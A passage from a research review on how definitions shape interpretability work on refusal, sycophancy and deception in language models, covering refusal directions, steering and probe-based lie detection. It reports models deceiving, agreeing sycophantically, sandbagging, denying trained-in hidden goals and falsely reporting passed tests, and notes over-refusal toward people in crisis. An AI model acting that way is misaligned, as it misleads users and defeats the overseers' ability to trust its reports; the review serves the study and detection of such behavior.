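The order also seems backward, since a model presumably has to detect a problem before it can refuse. This may be because Son and colleagues looked only at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found a representation of the response rather than of the harm. The model could have detected the nonexistent office or the private person a few tokens earlier, and the late layers at the last token might then be choosing words to express that reason.

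### One behavior or two

Two findings support treating refusal as one behavior. The directions for the two kinds of refusal largely overlap, and adding either direction generally made models refuse more of the control prompts of both kinds. This effect was large in the further-trained Llama and small in the further-trained Gemma. Someone who only wants to predict whether a model will decline could reasonably treat the two kinds as one.

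One argument for counting these responses as two behaviors comes from ordinary language. A person who can't give the phone number of a nonexistent office isn't refusing to give it, because refusing implies that one could have done otherwise. The two responses also need different corrections. A model that invents phone numbers needs to detect more reliably when it lacks the information, while a model that gives out private ones needs to apply a rule. The responses can also have different training histories. In the further-trained models, separate training favored one response because it avoided false answers and the other because it avoided harm. On a selected-effect account, the shared direction could therefore have two functions.

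Further training also made the two directions slightly less similar in all three model families. This is consistent with training being able to separate the two behaviors, but the changes are small, between 0.01 and 0.05.

Son and colleagues don't report a double dissociation. They ablated attention heads that contribute to the knowledge-specific part and found that this part shrank, which shows where the signal comes from. They don't report whether the model then stopped declining unanswerable questions while still declining unsafe ones, or the reverse. In one example, adding the type-specific parts changed the reason a model gave for declining. This suggests that these parts affect the explanation, but not that either kind of refusal depends on them.

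For now, the evidence best fits a model that recognizes problems in two ways but declines in largely the same way. Whether that counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether "refusal" includes recognizing the problem, as in the invented example of dangerous and incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues could therefore be right that different refusals have distinct directions, while Arditi and colleagues could also be right that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests.

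### When refusing is the unsafe reply

Someone who tells a model about suicidal thoughts may be asking for support, and a refusal leaves them without it, so refusal is not the safe outcome here that most studies assume it to be. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and had another model sort the replies into five categories: nonresponsive, explicit refusal, deferral, generic non-engagement and engaged. Giving a crisis line's number counts as deferral only if it replaces a real response.

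The team computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm. This direction predicted which posts a model would refuse to engage with, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether the direction also causes these refusals, the team removed it and compared the replies. The figures below come from a sample of Reddit posts, about half of which the model had originally refused.

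| Share of replies | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-mini without the direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 19.7% | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Any refusal, including deferral and non-engagement | 35.3% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| Names the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% | 38.4% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| At least one risk flagged in the reply | 44.7% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.9% |

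The definition of refusal changes the result for Phi-4-mini. When the direction is removed, the model's explicit refusals nearly disappear, but about half of the broader category remains. Counting only set phrases would therefore suggest that the direction controls refusal almost completely. In Llama, both categories all but disappear, so the definition hardly matters.

The replies also named the danger less often and had more problems, such as inattention to what the person had written or inaccurate information. By contrast, guidance written by clinicians reduced both refusals and flagged risks. When the team put the refusal signal back into Phi-4-mini while keeping the guidance, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a flagged risk. Most of the improvement from the guidance therefore didn't depend on the refusal direction. A model assigned the risk scores, so they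 aren't evidence of how a person in distress would experience the replies.

### When the answer has to be a letter

The format of the answer can affect whether a model refuses as much as the subject does. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with open-ended versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused a substantial share of the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. They chose the correct letter about equally often whether or not they had refused the open-ended version.

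The definition of refusal changed with the question format. For open questions, the researchers sampled replies of up to 256 tokens and searched for refusal phrases. For multiple choice, they counted a refusal if the most likely next token was anything other than A, B, C or D. A model that picked a letter and then added a warning would count as answering.

The internal measurements suggest that the difference extends beyond the scoring. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the open-form activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The same comparison in Qwen was too noisy to confirm the pattern.

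Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they ablated the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a typical first word of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests some competition, but at 0.05 the model is still unlikely to refuse, so most of the suppression remains unexplained.

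The instruction to answer with a letter lowered the refusal score wherever it appeared in the prompt. A low score on a multiple-choice test could mean that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that the model would share that knowledge if asked an open question.

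## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is usually harder than refusal to recognize from the reply alone. "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic only if the user was wrong or the model would have told someone else the opposite. Sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery, so a definition needs a standard for how much agreement or praise is appropriate. Researchers have used at least five definitions, each with a different standard.

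| What counts as sycophancy | What a researcher needs to know besides the reply |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim that the model knows to be false | The truth, and the model's answer when nobody states an opinion |
| Giving way under pushback | The model's first answer, and whether the pushback contained a good reason |
| Adopting the user's opinion | What the model tells a user with the opposite opinion |
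| Flattery | How good the user's work or question is |
| Protecting the user's self-image | How another person would have responded |

A reply can be sycophantic under one definition but not another. A model that corrects its own mistake after "Are you sure?" has changed its answer under pushback, but it hasn't agreed with anything false. A model that answers "You are brilliant, but 18 − 12 is 6, not 5" flatters the user while disagreeing.

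### How far the definitions diverge

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviors they cover by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table gives the number of papers in each category, and a paper can appear in several.

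| | Checkable claims | Opinions | User's abilities or character | User's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed about what it includes. The reliability of a single rater was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The reliability of the average rating was 0.960, but averaging 106 raters produces that figure even when they agree this weakly. The highest-rated behavior was changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21.

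The choice of definition can reverse a ranking of models. According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on the benchmark SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models validate and frame things when giving personal advice.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) examines what people perceive as sycophantic. It draws on dictionary definitions, which mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people for personal gain, and on an earlier account of "social sycophancy" as excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image. In three studies, 877 participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.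 The researchers dropped the items about sincerity because they gave inconsistent results, although the dictionaries treat insincerity as central.

The three groups correlated differently with trust in the third study: −0.34 for obsequiousness, 0.25 for excitement and 0.02 for uncritical agreement. Rehani and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor behind all three and concluded that sycophancy is one construct with several dimensions. The design of the second and third studies may explain part of that factor. The chatbots had instructions either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery rose and fell together. A common factor in people's ratings is also weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

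### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked inside models for separate representations of agreement and praise. They divided agreement by whether the answer is correct:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model gives another answer | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

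A model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's mistaken belief that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement if both correctly give 6.

A model that doesn't know the answer may repeat a false claim out of ignorance, so the team kept only questions that the model answered reliably when nobody stated an opinion. The correct answer had to satisfy two conditions:

- ln p(correct answer) − ln p(best alternative) ≥ 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable
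- at least 80% of 50 sampled answers are correct

The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. To study praise, the team added phrases such as "That was such an insightful question" to some replies, and neutral remarks such as "That's a passable question" to control replies. The team introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so praise for a simple subtraction was hardly deserved.

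The team computed a direction for each behavior by comparing activations at the end of replies that showed it with those at the end of all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity partly recovered from layer 30 onward. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Classification results from Llama-3.3-70B fit the same pattern. Classification from early layers separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but labeled about half of genuine agreement as sycophantic. Classification from late layers was correct for about 93% of the agreeing replies.

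The team then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the change in the targeted behavior, averaged across layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other two behaviors is in parentheses.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
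| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering each behavior therefore changed it much more than it changed the others. But the unsteered models almost never agreed sycophantically on the questions left after filtering, so this experiment mainly shows that steering can create sycophantic agreement. It doesn't show that steering can remove sycophantic agreement that occurs without it.

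Steering had small effects on two outside benchmarks, which are a harder test. On questions from TruthfulQA, without the knowledge filter, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3% and barely changed genuine agreement, which fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. In SYCON-Bench, a user holds on to a false belief for several turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. The effect was hardly selective on the number of times the model changed sides, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic-agreement direction and 0.10 with the genuine-agreement direction.

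Vennemeyer and colleagues list other limits. They studied only three behaviors, leaving out others such as emotional validation and mimicry. They had no naturalistic benchmark for praise. They used only linear methods on the residual stream, so they don't claim that their description of these behaviors is the only or most complete one. How sycophantic agreement relates to deception remains open.

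### One agreement signal and one truth signal

These results are also compatible with a model that has only one kind of agreement. Suppose the activation at the end of a reply contains a vector *a* if the model agrees with the user and a perpendicular vector *t* if its answer is true. Genuine agreement then contributes *a* + *t*, sycophantic agreement *a*, correct disagreement *t*, and incorrect disagreement neither. If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives these directions:

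- genuine agreement: ⅔(*a* + *t*)
- sycophantic agreement: ⅔(*a* − *t*)

The cosine between them is

(‖*a*‖² − ‖*t*‖²) / (‖*a*‖² + ‖*t*‖²)

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, *t* would be close to zero and the cosine close to 1. Once *t* reached 93% of the length of *a*, the cosine would be 0.07.

This simple model also predicts selective steering. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the language model toward agreeing and toward false answers. Both effects favor the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right. Sycophantic agreement would therefore rise while genuine agreement stayed about the same, even though the language model had no separate mechanism for either.

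Researchers could test this explanation by finding a truth direction from statements that involve no user and removing it from the activations. If the two agreement directions then became nearly parallel in the middle layers, truth probably accounted for most of the difference between them.

### How the contrast defines "the sycophancy direction"

Researchers still often look for a single sycophancy direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, extracts one from pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then measures how strongly the data from each stage of training activates it. As with refusal, what such a direction represents depends on the comparison. In the simple model above, three reasonable comparisons give three different directions:

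| Comparison | Direction |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement minus correct disagreement | *a* − *t* |
| Sycophantic agreement minus genuine agreement | −*t* |
| All agreement minus all disagreement | *a* |

A team could call any of these directions "the sycophancy direction", even though the second contains no information about agreement and the third contains none about truth.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) applies the third comparison to Llama-3-8B. The model received opposite opinions in separate conversations, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". A topic counted as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Buchan computed a direction from disagreeing and agreeing replies and used it to steer the model toward disagreement. Before steering, the model agreed around 95% of the time both on sycophantic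 topics and with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering reduced agreement on sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with true statements by 14%.

The direction is therefore not specific to sycophancy, though it affects sycophantic agreement far more. A test using only false statements would have missed the side effect, because the model already almost never agreed with clearly false ones. The gap between 89% and 14% may partly reflect the choice of topics, since most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, on which a model's answers may be easier to change.

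A second comparison prompt can separate a user's opinion from the processing needed to give any answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. The opinion changes the model's answer, so patching between the two finds both heads that carry the opinion and heads that retrieve whatever answer the model gives. The paper therefore added a version with no opinion in which two answers swapped letters, so the correct letter changed. Heads that matter in both comparisons probably retrieve answers, while heads that matter only in the opinion comparison probably carry the opinion.

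In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion heads came earlier in the network, and ablating a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. Eight of the top ten heads were the same for open-ended questions. Giving way to "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest an answer, depended on a different set of heads. Adopting a stated opinion and giving way under pushback therefore seem to have partly different mechanisms, even when both produce the same wrong answer.

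Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether the user is essential to sycophancy. They added false claims to questions that four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, could answer correctly. The models adopted a claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or textbook, than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer. That is some evidence against the idea that models agree in order to win the user's approval.

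They then took two smaller models and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the team chose the weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors share some but not all of their mechanism. On a selected-effect account, factual sycophancy could be a by-product of a mechanism whose function is to use new information. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that this mechanism also produces overly positive feedback or social sycophancy.

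### Facts and opinions in two models

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophancy into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, the model first corrects a false claim, then accepts that the user was right after the user pushes back. In the opinion cases, it first takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view.

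GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 openings of each kind. The user's second message was always one of ten blunt phrases, such as "No, that's not true." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether the model had given in to the user. A human agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. The final data for each model and subject contained 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

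The table shows AUROC scores for probes, the largest change in the sycophancy rate under steering (in percentage points), and the cosine between the two steering vectors.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
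| Factual vector on factual sycophancy | 68 | 22 |
| Factual vector on opinion sycophancy | 82 | 19 |
| Opinion vector on opinion sycophancy | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion vector on factual sycophancy | 64 | 11 |
| Cosine between vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The two kinds of sycophancy are nearly unified in Gemma and largely separate in Llama. A researcher who studied only one of these models could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion. The distinction between fact and opinion is equally clear in both sets of prompts, so the concept alone doesn't determine whether a model handles the two cases differently.

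Gemma had the more unified representation but the larger difference in behavior between factual and opinion conversations. Before the team balanced the data, Gemma gave way in 74% of factual conversations and 26% of opinion conversations, excluding unclear replies. Llama gave way in 34% and 44%, respectively.

Baez and colleagues based their approach on the test of double dissociation, but the steering results for Llama show a clear dissociation in only one direction. The opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual vector was hardly selective, changing opinion sycophancy by 19 points and factual sycophancy by 22.

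Sycophancy may look more unified in Gemma than it is, because the team read the activations after the whole reply, and sycophantic replies about facts and about opinions can contain similar phrases, such as "You're right to push back". A classifier given only the text scored 0.97 on Gemma's factual cases and 0.91 on its opinion cases, almost as high as the probes. In Llama, the text classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the activations added more than in Gemma. Training the text classifier on one subject and testing it on the other would show how much of the probes' transfer could come from wording. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have removed every irrelevant difference between the datasets.

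### Is one broad direction enough?

A developer who only wants a less sycophantic model might not care how many mechanisms are involved. Llama is a good test because its two kinds of sycophancy are largely separate. Even in Llama, a probe trained on a mixture of both scored 0.92 on each. Baez and colleagues also compared steering with one vector computed from both kinds and steering with two vectors with separately adjustable strengths. The table gives the lowest sycophancy rates they reached within their limit on unclear replies.

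| Steering in Llama-3.1-8B | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vector | 11% | 14% |
| Two separate vectors | 9% | 7% |

The combined vector works well against factual sycophancy, but separate vectors halve the remaining opinion sycophancy. Part of the improvement may come from having more settings to try. The lowest rates of factual and opinion sycophancy may also occur at different pairs of vector strengths, so a developer might not get both at once.

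A broad direction can work because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a difference between averages overlaps with the linear signals that separate the groups, even if the labels mix several behaviors. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar pattern when they prompted Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three kinds of agreement were separable in the model's activations but shared one dominant direction. However, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction for giving way to the user in the models tested.

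The stronger objection to a broad direction is that steering with it can also reduce behavior developers want to keep. Steering toward disagreement made Llama-3-8B less likely to affirm true statements. The same tradeoff appears between unsteered models. Shapira and colleagues gave models both correct and incorrect suggestions, and Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On a test with only false suggestions from users, Opus 5 would have appeared much less sycophantic, and the results would not have shown that it also ignored most of the good advice.

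## Deception

A model shows sycophantic agreement if it knows that 18 − 12 is 6 but agrees with a user who says it is 5. Whether it has also lied depends on how researchers define a lie, and whether it has deceived the user depends on what it was trying to do and what the user now believes. Deception is harder to specify than refusal because researchers can't answer either question from the reply alone.

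### What the definitions combine

Definitions of lying and deception draw on four ingredients:

- a false statement
- a contrary belief, meaning that the speaker thinks the statement is false
- an intention to mislead
- a false belief that someone else forms as a result

In the standard philosophical accounts that Williams and colleagues summarize, lying is making a false statement to someone without believing it, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. A lie can therefore fail to deceive anyone, and a football player can deceive an opponent without saying anything, by feinting.

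Philosophers disagree about the details of how to define deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that some require intent, to exclude people who mislead by accident, while others count people as deceivers even if they don't think their claim is false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts to language models a definition from psychology that includes failed attempts to deceive and attempts to maintain a false belief.

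Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is controversial, so AI researchers often leave one or both out of their definitions of lying and deception. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" for any falsehood. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animals, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) includes both, defining a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model intends the listener to accept. But its test compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, which measures only the contradiction, so the intention has to be inferred from the pressure.

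Williams and colleagues point out a problem with the purely behavioral definitions. If deception is defined only by its effect on users, a model can deceive without any particular internal process, so there is much less reason to look for deception inside the model.

The table applies five definitions to six invented cases.

| Case | False statement | Contrary to belief | Lie with intent to mislead | Intentionally causes a false belief | Misleading effect |
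|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the model cites a paper that doesn't exist but that it treats as real | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, unless the definition excludes honest error |
| Role-play: at the user's request, it plays a conspiracy theorist and says the Moon landing was faked | Yes | Depends on whose belief counts | No | No | No |
| Instructed falsehood: the user asks for one false sentence about whales | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
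| Omission: selling a car, it leaves out a defect so that the buyer will think the car is sound | No | No | No | Yes, if the buyer is fooled | Yes |
| Sycophantic agreement: it knows the answer is 6 and says "Yes, 5" | Yes | Yes | Only if it means to mislead | Only if it means to, and if keeping a false belief alive counts | Yes |
| Strategic lie: a trading agent denies having had a tip so that it can keep trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the listener is fooled | Yes |

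All five definitions can count the strategic lie as deception, but no two agree on every case. Lie detectors have particular trouble with the omission, because the model says nothing false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models also deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Hallucination causes the opposite problem, a false statement without deception, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that older honesty benchmarks often confuse a lack of knowledge with active deception.

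### Probes trained on instructions to lie

The definition of deception affects which mechanism researchers find because it guides which examples they contrast when training a probe. Researchers who define lies as false statements will compare true and false sentences, and the resulting probe will measure something like truth. Those who define lies by intention can keep the sentence fixed and vary whether the model has been told to be honest.

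*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach and became the usual starting point for later work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example is a simple factual sentence, such as one about the size of the blue whale, inserted as the model's reply. The sentence appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. The last five tokens of the reply are left out, so most of the probe's input comes from before the point where the sentence becomes true or false.

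The probe transferred well, scoring above 0.96 AUROC on tests that included a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. But it also flagged some honest replies as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The standard probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. It scored 0.374, worse than chance, on the "known facts" part of MASK, where a role pressures the model to say something false. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of factual sentences explained 2.5%.

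The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across the ten sets. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best type for each set raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is an upper bound because they chose each probe after seeing its score. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each type and checked how well the matching probe did. It beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three on only eight. Six of the probes also gave very similar scores to one another, so the 16 types don't correspond to 16 separate mechanisms.

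Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, but one of their examples suggests another reading. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react to truthful answers when the role calls for a lie, in which case it measures departure from the role rather than dishonesty.

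### When the truth and the instructed answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolates this ambiguity in a game small enough to label completely. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning the letter.

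| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The two right-hand columns are identical there, so training on the truth and training on the prescribed answer are the same calculation and give the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the columns are opposites, which leads to a simple identity:

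AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A score near 0 for truth is therefore a score near 1 for the prescribed answer. A probe that ranks nearly every case backward still distinguishes true from false, so the low score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

To separate the two labels, Jayabahu trained a second probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would now be wrong on the rival half of its training data. The table gives AUROC scores for the true bit at the final layer, on new conversations with rivals.

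| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but with other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

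The model in the last row had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, so it was right about half the time by chance. Its ally-only probe still mostly tracked the truth. Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will track, and that label can differ between training runs or even between layers. In several of these models, the ally-only probe tracked the truth perfectly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

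Jayabahu notes several limits on what the mixed probe shows. It had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, so some of the improvement might come from the extra data. It also needs labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The prompt contains the bit, so the probe might read a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance until after layer 16 of Gemma and later reached 1.000. This makes simple copying unlikely, but no model in that version deceived reliably. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the fully deceptive Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The truth can be read from this direction, but there is little sign that the model uses the direction to choose an answer.

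A second experiment suggests that training a new probe for each condition can mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions about rivals. Probes retrained for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had inverted the model's representation of truth. A single probe, trained on another wording and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, both probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

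Instruction pairs have a related problem, because their labels record whether the model was told to lie, not whether it lied. Suppose a model lies 5% of the time after the honest instruction and 85% of the time after the dishonest one. If the two instructions are equally common, the instruction matches the model's behavior in (95% + 85%) / 2 = 90% of cases, so a probe can do well by detecting the instruction alone. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish the two instructions even on inserted replies that made no claim about the bit and so couldn't be lies.

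### Following the persona or the facts

The secret-bit game is artificial, but similar failures appear with ordinary questions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 question-and-answer pairs from three models, half of them answered in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters who reject established facts. They define a lie by what the model says as a default assistant, so a flat-earther's claim that the Earth is flat counts as a lie even though it is sincere for the character. They chose this definition because a user receives the same false information either way.

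The first column of scores below compares the character's answers with the default assistant's. The two have different system prompts, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second column, both answers come after the character's prompt. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeys it. All scores are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B.

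| What the probe learned to separate | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statement after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
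| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, including some where the instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe drops from 0.862 to 0.438 when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. This drop is not a failure under a definition of lying that excludes a character's sincere statements. The compliance test result is harder to attribute to a difference in definitions, because no one defines honesty as putting an answer in square brackets.

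The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. As in Jayabahu's mixed training, its examples include cases where obeying the instructions means saying something false, so its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising and the 0.976 is better evidence. The team expects other confounds to turn up. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

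Detectors that read only text can fail in the same way. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detector had learned to recognize the models, so it caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

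*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, and leaves intention out of the definition. This definition can include a statement that happens to be true, but it excludes misleading statements that the model believes to be true.

They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

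- The conversation clearly establishes it, for example through the output of a tool.
- The model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and stops saying it under pressure.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

Some falsehoods contradict evidence in the conversation, so anyone who reads the transcript can spot them. For example, an agent may report that tests passed just after a tool has shown them failing. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these falsehoods contextual and the rest introspective. An introspective falsehood such as "I have no hidden goal" can't be identified from the words alone, because the same sentence may be true when another model says it. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a language model that read transcripts was the best detector overall on the Liars' Bench benchmark, but it couldn't detect lies that depended on what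 the speaking model knew.

The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, nearly all with contextual labels, because those labels hold for any competent model. Most are transcripts from existing datasets with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The original answer and the reply to the added question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A probe therefore can't rely on the word "yes" or on the honesty of the first answer alone.

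The team then tested whether probes trained on this data could detect introspective falsehoods.

| Test | Evidence of the model's belief | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes a multiple-choice answer after a hint | It gave the same answer 10 times out of 10 without the hint | Near the maximum for the best probe on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters |
| Models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions | Mostly indirect: another model judges whether the answer is false | At least 0.98 for all but the smallest model |
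| Eight models deny a hidden goal that they were trained to have | Their training | 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.83 and 0.81 for two, 0.63 for one |

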